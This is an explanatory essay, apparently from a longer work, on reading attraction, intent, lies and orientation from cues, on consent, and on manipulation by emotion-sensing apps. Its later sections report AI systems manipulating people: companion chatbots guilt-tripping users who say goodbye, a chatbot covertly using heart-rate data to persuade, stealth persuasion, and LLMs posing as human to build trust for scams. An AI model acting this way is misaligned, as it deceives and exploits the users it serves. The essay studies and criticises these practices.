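If 30% of 1,000 people are interested, those 300 people produce 210 positive readings, and the 700 others also produce 210. A message reading "he's interested" would therefore be wrong half the time. If only 10% are interested, it would be wrong about four times out of five.

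This is quick to work out using odds. An interested person is 70/30, or 7/3, times as likely to get a positive reading as an uninterested person, so a positive reading multiplies the odds of interest by 7/3. If 30% of people are interested, the odds start at 3 to 7 and become 1 to 1. If 10% are interested, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 7 to 27.

A vendor can make the same detector look good by testing it on equal numbers of interested and uninterested people, as in the first row. *Can third-party observers detect attraction in others based on subtle nonverbal cues?* used an equal split because it makes guessing easy to recognise. But applying the positive predictive value from such a test to a bar or an office would be badly misleading.

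Negative readings are correct much more often. When 10% of people are interested, the detector gives 660 negative readings, of which 630 (95%) are correct. Someone who assumed that nobody was interested would be right 90% of the time without the detector.

This imaginary detector is considerably better than the accelerometers. If the scores of interested and uninterested people follow two bell curves of equal width, a sensitivity and specificity of 70% correspond to an AUC of about 0.77, while the best AUC in the study by Vargas Quiros and colleagues, 0.61, corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 58%. At 58%, a positive reading would be correct 37% of the time if 30% of people were interested, and 13% of the time if 10% were, so Ruth would have learned almost nothing from it.

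Taking a new reading every minute would help a lot only if the errors were independent. Two positive readings from the 70% detector would then raise the chance of interest from 30% to 70%, or from 10% to 38%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever caused an error in the first minute will usually still be present in the second. If Daniel smiles at everyone, for example, the app will keep misreading his politeness as interest throughout the call.

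## How well intent can be inferred

Even if Ruth's app correctly reported that Daniel was attracted to her, she wouldn't know whether he was going to ask her out. That depends on his intent, or plan to act, which is harder to validate than an emotion. A researcher can ask Daniel what he feels while he is feeling it, but a plan concerns something that hasn't happened yet. After four minutes he may have no settled plan, or he may form one and drop it when Ruth says she wants four children. He may also hide what he intends. PsyPost (2019) describes research by Mons Bendixen and colleagues in Norway, in which men tended to play down their signals of sexual interest.

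The following three people would all look interested:

- Daniel is strongly attracted to Ruth but has decided not to date anyone until his divorce is final. An app that reported attraction would be right, but a prediction that he will ask her out would be wrong.
- A guest at a party flirts with everyone because she enjoys it. Software could detect the flirting perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants to happen next.
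- A stranger follows Ruth to a bus stop and asks for her number. She smiles, laughs at his joke and says "maybe another time", because she is afraid of how he would take a refusal. Her only plan is to get away.

To score software on such cases, a developer needs to know what each person intended. Daniel's later actions are imperfect evidence of what he intended, since Ruth might ask him out first.

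Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, point out that there is "no direct gauge of intentions". They suggest that women may understate their own sexual intentions to protect their reputations, and overstate those of other women, whom they may see as rivals. If so, women's true intentions lie somewhere between their ratings of themselves and their ratings of other women, which gives researchers a range but not the single label per clip that developers need.

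### How well people recognise flirting

In *Accurately Detecting Flirting* (2015), Hall, Xing and Brooks had 52 pairs of students who didn't know each other talk for 10 to 12 minutes. Each student then reported privately whether they had flirted and whether their partner had.

| | Partner saw flirting | Partner saw none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they flirted | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Said they did not | 13 | 66 | 79 |
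| Total | 20 | 84 | 104 |

Partners noticed 28% of the flirting, and when there was none, they correctly said so 84% of the time. When they thought someone was flirting, they were right 7 times out of 20. Overall, they were right 70% of the time, but they would have been right 76% of the time if they had always answered "no".

Outside observers did worse. In a second experiment, 261 students watched one-minute clips with sound, each showing one person from these conversations. They saw flirting in 38% of the clips of people who had flirted and in 34% of the clips of people who hadn't.

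In Hall and colleagues' study, observers saw flirting almost as often when it was absent as when it was present. They saw it in 42% of clips when every clip in a set showed it, and must have seen it in 39% when none did, since they were right about the other 61%. The researchers conclude that the absence of flirting is easier to detect than its presence, but people who seldom answer "yes" will be right about most non-flirts even if they can't tell the difference.

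Romantic intent can be hard to read even for someone paying close attention. According to *Instrumental Flirting*, flirting is deliberately ambiguous because it lets people gauge someone's interest in a way they can easily disown if the other person doesn't respond. Better software can't recover information that the sender deliberately withheld.

### Why people misread sexual interest

Many studies have found that men see more sexual interest in women's behaviour than women report. Haselton and Buss explain this by the costs of two errors. Suppose a man thinks that a woman is interested with probability *p*. If he approaches and she isn't interested, he pays a cost *F*, such as wasted effort. If he doesn't approach and she is interested, he pays a cost *M*, the missed opportunity. Approaching has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which means when:

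*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed opportunity costs nine times as much as a rejection, he should approach whenever *p* is above 10%. Error management theory holds that missed opportunities cost ancestral men more offspring than failed approaches did, so evolution biased men towards seeing interest. It predicts the opposite bias in women's judgments of men's commitment, because trusting an uncommitted man could leave a woman to raise a child alone. (*F* includes only the man's costs. A developer who set an app's threshold this way would be ignoring the cost to the woman.)

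In one study, 217 undergraduates rated how far eight behaviours, such as smiling at someone at a party, indicated sexual interest. On a scale from 1 to 7, men averaged 3.70 and women 3.39. Men gave higher ratings than women did whether the behaviour was a woman's or a man's. A bias that evolved to stop men missing chances with women doesn't obviously explain the higher ratings for men's behaviour.

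The theory also has a gap, because under the formula a man with perfectly accurate beliefs could still approach at *p* = 10%. A low threshold for acting doesn't require him to misread anyone. Perilloux and Kurzban (2015) favour this explanation in *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* Men in their studies kept to their ratings even when they had an incentive to be truthful, and women thought that other women understated their intentions. Men may therefore be reading women fairly accurately and acting on slim chances. But women's opinions about other women are also a doubtful standard, for the reason that Haselton and Buss gave.

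*Perceptual mechanisms that characterize gender differences in decoding women's sexual intent* (Farris, Treat and colleagues, 2008) tested whether men have a lower threshold than women for seeing sexual interest. According to Live Science's *Clueless Guys Can't Read Women*, 280 undergraduates sorted 280 photographs of women into friendly, sexually interested, sad and rejecting. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that men mistook friendliness for sexual interest 12% of the time and women 8.7%. Men also mistook sexual interest for friendliness more often (37.8% versus 31.9%), an error that a lower threshold would have reduced.

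Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart (*d*′) from how much evidence they need before saying yes (*c*):

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. A rough calculation without the sad and rejecting options gives a *d*′ of 1.49 for men and 1.83 for women, and a *c* of 0.43 for men and 0.44 for women. The men were worse at telling interest from friendliness, but they needed about as much evidence as the women. Farris and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a fuller model.

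Their correct answers came from surveys of other students, though, so an "error" was a disagreement with other viewers.

In *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest* (2019), Lee, Sidari and colleagues had 1,226 students hold 3,850 three-minute meetings, after which both people rated their own sexual interest and their partner's from 1 to 7. People's guesses about their partner's interest depended far more on their own interest than on their partner's. The guess rose by 0.54 points when the rater's own interest was one standard deviation higher, but by only 0.08 points when the partner's was.

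Men's estimates were 0.44 points higher than women's, but the gap shrank to 0.03 once the researchers accounted for raters' own interest, their openness to casual sex and how attractive they thought they were. Defenders of error management theory can answer that evolution may have produced the bias by leading people to project their own interest onto others. That is possible, but they would then need another prediction to distinguish the theory from plain projection.

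Most of this research studied students. In *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age*, Obrecht and Agrillo (2026) found an average participant age of 22.9 across 83 studies and no attempts to replicate the overperception bias in people over 40. They also cite evidence that men in long-term relationships underestimate their partners' interest.

### What a model would learn from these judgments

Suppose a developer trains a flirting detector on labels from observers like those in the study by Hall and colleagues. Of 1,000 clips, 240 show flirting, about the rate in the original conversations. The observers label 91 of these (38%) as flirting, along with 258 (34%) of the other 760. A model that reproduced every label would score 100% on the developer's benchmark, but only 26% of the clips it labeled as flirting would show any, compared with 24% of clips picked at random.

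Using the majority view of many observers removes errors that differ from person to person but preserves the errors they share. Clothing is a likely source of shared errors. In *Heterosocial Perceptual Organization*, men were less sensitive to women's sadness, rejection and friendliness when the women were dressed provocatively, and more inclined to read a positive expression as sexual interest. A model trained on labels from such men could learn to treat the clothing as a signal of interest. Landwehr, Landwehr and Schmidt (2026) explain in *A Dress Is (Still) Not a Yes* that a woman's dress is weak evidence of her response to one particular man because everyone in a club can see it.

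Labels from the conversation partner contain a different error. If Lee and colleagues are right about projection, a model trained on men's estimates of women's interest would partly learn which women the men liked. Self-reports avoid both problems but may be too low if people understate their intentions.

### Why interest is not sexual consent

Suppose that a future app overcame all these difficulties and read sexual interest perfectly. It still couldn't tell a user that the other person had consented to sex:

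1. Sexual consent is a permission that one person gives another for a particular act, and can withdraw at any time.
2. People give permission by deciding to give it, and being attracted to someone isn't a decision.
3. A person can therefore be interested without consenting.
4. So a reading of interest, however accurate, doesn't establish consent.

Two examples illustrate the third step. Ruth may want to sleep with Daniel but decide against it because she has a partner, has no contraception or would rather wait. Conversely, a couple trying for a baby may both freely agree to sex on an evening when neither feels much desire.

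Some legal philosophers think consent is a state of mind rather than the act of giving permission, and that words are only evidence of it. On this view a mind-reading device could in principle detect consent, but it would have to detect Ruth's decision to allow a particular act, which is different from wanting it. If Ruth only plans to say yes later tonight, she hasn't consented yet, and she may change her mind.

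Treating an app's estimate of interest as consent is even worse when someone withdraws consent. If Ruth says "stop" while the app displays "interested, 95%", Daniel must stop, and the 95% gives him no reason to hesitate.

A false reading could also do harm. *Gender Differences in Sexual Coercion Perpetration* describes how someone who mistakes another person's behaviour for sexual interest may come to see coercion as more acceptable, even if the other person later shows a lack of interest. Most misreadings lead to nothing worse than embarrassment, as Farris and colleagues stressed. But a user who wanted to ignore a refusal could cite an app's confident estimate of interest as justification.

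### Could a tool warn of discomfort?

This argument doesn't apply to a more modest tool that would never report interest and would only warn a user that the other person seemed uncomfortable. Such a warning gives the user a reason to stop or to ask, without granting permission for anything. A false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary "are you all right?"

The University of Iowa's *Participants more able to accurately interpret women's nonverbal cues after instruction, feedback* (2016) reports that college-aged men judged women's level of sexual interest more accurately after training. This is some evidence that people can be taught to read cues better, but it doesn't show that software can read them or that better judgments change what men do.

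The main danger is that a user will take the absence of a warning as permission to proceed. Suppose the other person is uncomfortable on 200 of 1,000 dates, and the tool gives a warning on 70% of those dates and 30% of the rest. It would give no warning on 620 dates, and on 60 of them, nearly one in ten, the other person would be uncomfortable. A user who took the lack of a warning as permission would be worse off than one who had no tool and paid attention.

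To justify selling such a tool, a developer would need private reports of discomfort, collected once the person read was away from their date and could speak freely. The test would have to include people like Ruth at the bus stop, who smile because they are uncomfortable, since these are the cases where a warning matters most and where the face is most misleading. It would also need a randomised trial to show that users stop or ask more often, and don't start treating silence as agreement. The trial should report results separately for men at risk of sexual aggression, who in *Heterosocial Perceptual Organization* were less sensitive to women's feelings than other men. (Whether the person read has agreed to the analysis is a separate question.)

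### Detecting lies from demeanour

Ruth's smile at the bus stop is a small deception. Researchers have tried for decades to detect deception from people's behaviour, with little success. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

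These experiments typically contain equal numbers of lies and truths, a convention that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. If only 5% of travellers at a border were lying, and a judge with these rates assessed them all, 6% of the people the judge accused would be lying.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) attributes poor lie detection mainly to liars and truth tellers behaving too much alike, and less to people looking for the wrong signs. Even a familiar cue such as looking away is unreliable. Some earlier studies cited in *Are you really looking at me?* found that liars made more eye contact, while others found that they made less. In that paper's own online interrogation game, honest witnesses looked down more than deceptive ones, perhaps because they were trying to remember.

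Software can combine many weak cues and sometimes scores well. *DecepGPT* (2026) reached 87.8% on clips from real trials. But that dataset has only 121 clips, and its labels come from the courts' decisions, so the score partly measures agreement with judges and juries. When the developers trained the model on two other datasets and tested it on a third, its accuracy averaged 60.1%.

*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 18 teams tried to build lie detectors for video and sound that would work across datasets. The winner scored 71.4%, and the next two teams scored 57.6% and 57.2%. Those two also scored very low on a measure that penalises missed lies, so their systems probably gave almost every clip the same answer. The winning team used software to describe facial movements in words, then passed the description to a language model. This approach is worth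 testing on new recordings.

Words may be more revealing than demeanour. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled 3,653 models that classified written or transcribed statements, and estimated an accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Large language models did no better than simpler methods. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and only 24% of the models were tested on independent data. More capable models may yet exceed this accuracy, but researchers would need more reliable labels of which statements are lies to find out.

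The US Transportation Security Administration acted on much weaker evidence. From 2007, its SPOT programme stationed officers at airports to watch for behavioural signs that a passenger might be dangerous. By 2013 the agency had spent about $900 million on the programme, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better.

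A passenger may be nervous just because they hate flying. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* quotes a passage in the same report about a 2008 finding by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON found no scientific evidence for using signs of fear or nervousness to infer what someone will do.

GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until such evidence existed. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, in part because it disputed GAO's analysis of the indicators. The programme continued, and Wandr.me's *US GAO says TSA BDO program is BS* reports that it employed the equivalent of 2,393 full-time officers and cost about $186 million in fiscal year 2016. SPOT relied on human observers, so its record doesn't prove that software would fail, but software that used the same indicators would also lack evidence to support them.

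The European Union funded an automated version, iBorderCtrl, in which a virtual policeman questioned travellers. The Intercept (2019) reported that the project involved security agencies in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, and that its reporter had to file a data access request to see her own result. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* reports that judges later refused to order the release of further details, ruling that commercial interests outweighed the public interest. Outsiders therefore can't properly check how well the system worked.

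### Sexual orientation from photographs

Some researchers have claimed to infer a lasting trait from the face. In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) used photographs from a US dating site and labelled people gay or heterosexual by the sex of the partners they were seeking. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, their model picked the gay man 81% of the time. Its accuracy for women was 71%. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges, who saw one photograph of each person, were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

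John Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, confirmed that such predictions are possible with 20,910 new dating photographs, at 68% for men and 77% for women. Researchers disagree about what the models detect. Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth influence both orientation and face shape. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov (2018), in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?*, attributed the result largely to grooming and pose, such as make-up, glasses, beards and the angle of a selfie. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that seven yes-or-no questions, mostly about appearance, could identify which of two women was a lesbian about 70% of the time without a photograph.

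Leuner's results complicate both explanations. His models' predictions held up when the same person changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or head position, which counts against the simplest version of the grooming account. But a model given only heavily blurred faces scored 63% for men and 72% for women, so much of the information came from colour and brightness rather than fine facial structure. Lighting, styling and choice of photograph could contribute to those scores.

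The photographs also came from people who had stated their orientation on a dating site and chosen pictures to attract partners. The results may not apply to passport photographs, or to people who keep their orientation private, whom exposure could harm most. Individual predictions were often wrong even on the original data. In a simulated group of 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay, only 47 of the 100 men Wang and Kosinski's model ranked most likely to be gay actually were.

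## How reading a person can become manipulation

An app that analyses Daniel during the call can show Ruth a label and suggest what she should say to him next. The company that runs the app can also use what it learns about Ruth to keep her subscribed. People influence each other all the time, usually harmlessly, so a definition of manipulation has to separate these uses from ordinary tact and salesmanship.

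### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often without their noticing. Persuasion gives someone reasons that they can weigh and reject. Coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, as when a boss threatens to sack an employee who won't work on Sunday, and the employee knows they are being pressured. Deception, which gives someone a false belief, is a common means of manipulation, but people can also manipulate with the truth, for example by mentioning a real danger to someone too tired to think it through.

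Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation differs from other kinds of influence because it is hidden. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how the other person makes decisions. They think the deepest harm is to autonomy, because people who don't know what is influencing them can't decide whether to go along with it.

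A rival view is that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator chooses a method because it works, and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons for acting. This kind of manipulation can be completely open. A man might sulk until his partner cancels her plans, even though she knows why he is sulking. Defenders of the hidden-influence account could reply that this is pressure, closer to mild coercion than to manipulation, but most people would call it manipulative.

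A tactful friend sees that Ruth is exhausted and waits until morning to tell her that she drinks too much. He has read her cues and timed his words without her knowing. But neither account counts this as manipulation, because he waited so that she could think clearly about what he said. If he had waited until she was exhausted to ask her for a loan, both accounts would count that as manipulation.

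A salesperson sees a customer yawn and says that the discount ends tonight. He is lying if it doesn't, but even if it does, and he has given a relevant reason to buy, he may have picked the moment because tired people check less. If the customer doesn't notice, this is condemned both by the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence and by the account that defines it as influence without concern for whether the choice suits the person. The two accounts disagree about a salesperson who cheerfully announces that he will flatter the customer into buying a car, and then does so. The first doesn't condemn him because he hides nothing, while the second does because he doesn't care whether the car suits the customer.

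The dating coach in Ruth's earpiece is harder to judge. Suppose the app detects a falter in Daniel's voice when he mentions his divorce, and whispers to Ruth, "Tell him you know how lonely that is." Daniel doesn't know that the app exists, so if the line plays on his loneliness, it is manipulation under the hidden-influence account. Under the careless-influence account, the answer depends on whether we are judging Ruth, who may mean every word, or the developer, who chose the line because it tends to produce second dates. If the app had instead whispered "You've interrupted him twice", it would have helped her listen to him, which is hard to call manipulation under either account. Daniel could still object on grounds of consent, because nobody asked him about the analysis.

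Software fits the careless-influence account well, because a program that selects messages by their success rate has no regard for anyone's reasons unless a developer builds that in. The drawback is that this account also condemns a great deal of ordinary advertising. The hidden-influence account picks out a more specific danger, that people can't resist an influence they don't know about. (The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI has its own tests.)

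### The feedback loop

A system that adapts to a person's cues repeats five steps:

1. It observes a cue, such as a drop in the user's voice.
2. It estimates a state, such as "lonely".
3. It chooses a message to suit that state.
4. It records the reaction, such as whether the user keeps talking.
5. It adjusts its estimate or its choice of message, and starts again.

Good teachers and therapists also read people's reactions and adjust to them. *Adapting the Number of Questions Based on Detected Psychological Distress* (Shidara, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy program that changes how many questions it asks according to how distressed the user seems. Whether such adjustment helps or exploits someone depends largely on which reaction the developer counts as a success, which can be less distress for a therapy program or more minutes of use for a companion app.

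Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, built a loop whose rules are simple enough to follow. A small robot bargained with students over a shared holiday while a camera tracked their faces. Software estimated each student's valence (negative to positive) and arousal (calm to excited), and the robot used changes in those estimates to decide how much to demand:

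next demand = last demand + *r*² × *e* − (1 − *r*²) × *b*

All demands are on a scale from 0 to 1. Here *r* is how far the student has been responding to the robot's moves, *e* is the emotional signal, from −1 to 1, and *b* reflects recent changes in the student's own offers. If *r* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.4, the emotional signal raises the demand by 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. (The robot blends this result with a schedule of concessions that counts for more as the deadline approaches.)

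The sign of *e* is positive if the changes in valence and arousal add up to zero or more. Suppose a student grows angry, so valence falls by 0.3 and arousal rises by 0.5. The sum is 0.2, so the robot stands firm, just as it would if the student were delighted. The rule could still be good at winning concessions even though it doesn't distinguish this anger from delight.

### Why the labels can be wrong

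This suggests a general argument about systems that influence people by reading them:

1. To influence someone, a system has to choose messages that make the wanted response more likely.
2. It can learn which messages work after which cues by recording how people respond.
3. It doesn't need the right name for the feeling behind the cues to do this.
4. So it can influence people even if its emotion labels are wrong.

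For example, a shopping app might label a slow, flat voice "sad" when the speaker is usually just tired. If people who speak that way buy more after a soothing message, the app will learn to send one, and the company loses no money by getting the label wrong.

Hong and colleagues' delivery robot is a real example of this. How much people liked its tailored apologies had no clear link to how accurately the model had read each person.

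An obvious objection is that poor readings make for poor targeting. Suppose a company has a soothing message and an urgent one. Half its customers are tired, and 12% of them buy after the soothing message but only 6% after the urgent one. For the other half, the figures are reversed. A company that can't tell the groups apart will sell to 9% of customers whichever message it sends. If a detector sorts a proportion *a* of customers correctly, then:

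share who buy = 12% × *a* + 6% × (1 − *a*)

A perfect detector raises sales from 9% to 12%. A detector that is right 70% of the time raises them to 10.2%, and one that is right 58% of the time, about the best accuracy achieved with the speed daters' accelerometers, raises them only to 9.48%. The objection is therefore correct about weak detectors, which add little influence over any one person. But across a million customers, the 58% detector would bring in 4,800 extra sales.

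Facebook's emotional contagion study, published in 2014, is the best-known case of a tiny effect on a very large number of people. Researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of about 690,000 users for a week without asking them. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words. The researchers classified posts by their words and did not analyze anyone's face or voice.

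Errors also matter less if they are consistent, because only random errors destroy the information a system can learn from. A detector that is right only 30% of the time would cut sales to 7.8% if the company trusted its labels, but a system that learns from sales would swap the two messages and reach 10.2%.

The argument has two limits. A system needs many responses to learn from, which a platform with a million users can collect but an app that listens to one four-minute date can't. Reading people also adds nothing if the same message works best on everybody.

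### Has anyone measured the gain from sensing emotion?

To isolate this gain, researchers would have to compare two systems that differ only in whether they receive real information about the person's state. No trial appears to have made this comparison yet, though two published in November 2026 come close.

Keskin and colleagues had 66 students negotiate twice with the robot, once while it used a fixed face-reading program and once while it used a version that had adapted to the student's face during a practice session and kept adapting. With the adapted version, concessions rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the students' moves, and the value of the final deal to the robot rose from 0.73 to 0.75. The students' own result barely changed.

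Both versions read faces, so the experiment doesn't show what the robot gained from reading them. The researchers also didn't check the readings against what the students felt. The adapted version learned from the fixed program's estimates, so training would not have corrected errors such as classifying concentration as anger. The result is also tentative, because in the first sessions alone the concession rates were 38.8% and 34.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

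In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and not mention the signals.

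Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Over the whole study, they moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

That is a large effect, but when Wei and colleagues turned sensing off, they removed the instructions as well as the signals. Being told to adapt its tone may have made the chatbot more persuasive, whatever the signals contained. With sensing on, it also asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which could have made it sound more convincing. A better test would include conversations in which the chatbot gets the same instructions but another person's heartbeat. If it were just as persuasive, accurate sensing would have contributed nothing.

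Telling people about the sensing may not protect them much. After the disclosure, sensing's advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the researchers found no clear change in how far it shifted opinions. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the order of the conversations could explain part of this. One participant said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

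Evidence on whether other kinds of personal information aid persuasion is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponent, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human who had none. Both the persuader and the information differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the information added. Wei and colleagues also cite large studies in which tailoring a message to the individual made it little more persuasive than a strong general one.

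A system that seems to notice users' feelings may gain their trust even if it doesn't change how they feel. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), users rated an emotion-sensitive support chatbot as more trustworthy and competent than an emotion-insensitive one, but the two groups' emotional states afterwards did not differ significantly.

### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

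Some of the clearest evidence of emotional manipulation comes from apps that needed no emotion recognition. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion chatbots do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

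| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, claims that the companion needed them, and hints at something they would miss. The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

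The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot wished them a peaceful day, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the plain goodbye did.

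Good manners explain part of this difference. Someone who hears "one more thing" will naturally ask what it is, whereas a polite farewell doesn't invite an answer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

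In a further experiment relevant to the dispute about secrecy, participants who read these exchanges rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so the influence was at least partly visible. But the "one more thing" line, the most effective tactic, did not make them significantly more inclined to stop using the app or complain about it, so a company that watched only for complaints would keep using it.

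Manipulation can also be pleasant. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested AI agents on 233 people. Appeals to pleasure made up 45.8% of the manipulative tactics the agents used on emotional decisions, while guilt trips made up 5.1%.

These apps complete the first steps of the loop because a goodbye is a cue, but it is one the user states outright. An app that also detected hesitation in a user's voice could plead only with the people most likely to give in. Whether that would work better than making the same plea to everyone is unknown.

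### Romance scams

Romance-baiting scammers spend weeks winning someone's affection or friendship, then steer them towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. Most were low-level workers, many of whom were victims of trafficking. In one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and build trust with them by text. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 reported using AI in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies.

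To test whether a language model could build trust by itself, researchers had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was a program. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the program and 18% for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the program, which one described as "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

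In a group this small, those percentages are about ten people and four people. The program recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have wanted one app more than the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and an experienced scammer would probably also have outperformed them. The study still shows that a program can gain a stranger's trust over a week without access to their face or voice.

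According to the insiders, the gangs leave the final stage, in which they take the money, to their most skilled people. Gressel and colleagues explain that this stage calls for improvisation and careful reading of emotional cues. The gangs apparently value reading people, though this is weaker evidence than a trial.

### How far AI persuasion goes

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with members of the public, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in four experiments with 6,923 people. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The debaters moved them 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the final experiment, people could donate some of a £1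 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote rather than from any special sensitivity to the other person. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. People also felt less understood by the limited model, so rapport may have helped somewhat, but their ratings of its arguments fell nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

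By the definitions above, much of this is persuasion, since the models gave people arguments they could consider. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. A model can therefore go from persuading people to deceiving them without their noticing. The effect on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

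People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that agreement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the topic fitted naturally into the conversation.

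This covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. If supporting a $1,500 monthly payment counts as a yes vote, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the covert campaign, a shift that could easily have been chance.

The main reason was that 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. So a chatbot that occasionally slips an argument into other conversations has little persuasive effect, at least on this issue.

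That is reassuring about politics but less so about dating and companion apps. Political persuasion depends on a suitable moment coming up, whereas a companion app designed to keep users talking has one whenever a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit goodbyes in 23.2% of conversations on one chatbot and 11.5% on another. A dating coach has an even easier opportunity to influence Ruth, because she has asked it for advice about the decision it might influence.

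Most of these experiments used text. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalised language models, suggests that hearing personal advice spoken aloud might feel more intimate or uncanny. If it feels more intimate, the text experiments will have understated what a voice assistant can do.

### When the user believes a false reading

A reading can also do harm when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. Suppose Ruth's app reports that Daniel is losing interest when he is only tired. She becomes guarded and ends the call early, he concludes that she doesn't like him, and neither writes again. The app's prediction now looks correct, and it will be labelled that way if the developer uses such outcomes as training data.

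This harm depends on the label being wrong, unlike the influence in the shopping example, which could work under any label. A more accurate detector would therefore reduce this harm but make deliberate targeting more effective, so a developer can't deal with both problems just by improving accuracy.

A company could also profit from a false reading. If the app displays "interest falling" beside an offer of paid coaching, Ruth's anxiety helps sell the coaching. She can't check the reading during the call, and the company earns the same whether the reading is right or wrong. If the company knows the readings are little better than guesses and presents them as facts, it is deceiving her.

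### Who may be harmed

Ruth is exposed to manipulation because she relies on the app and has told it what she wants, though she can switch it off. Daniel is also exposed, because he may hear lines that software chose for their effect on him. He doesn't know about the earpiece, so he has no reason to be on his guard.

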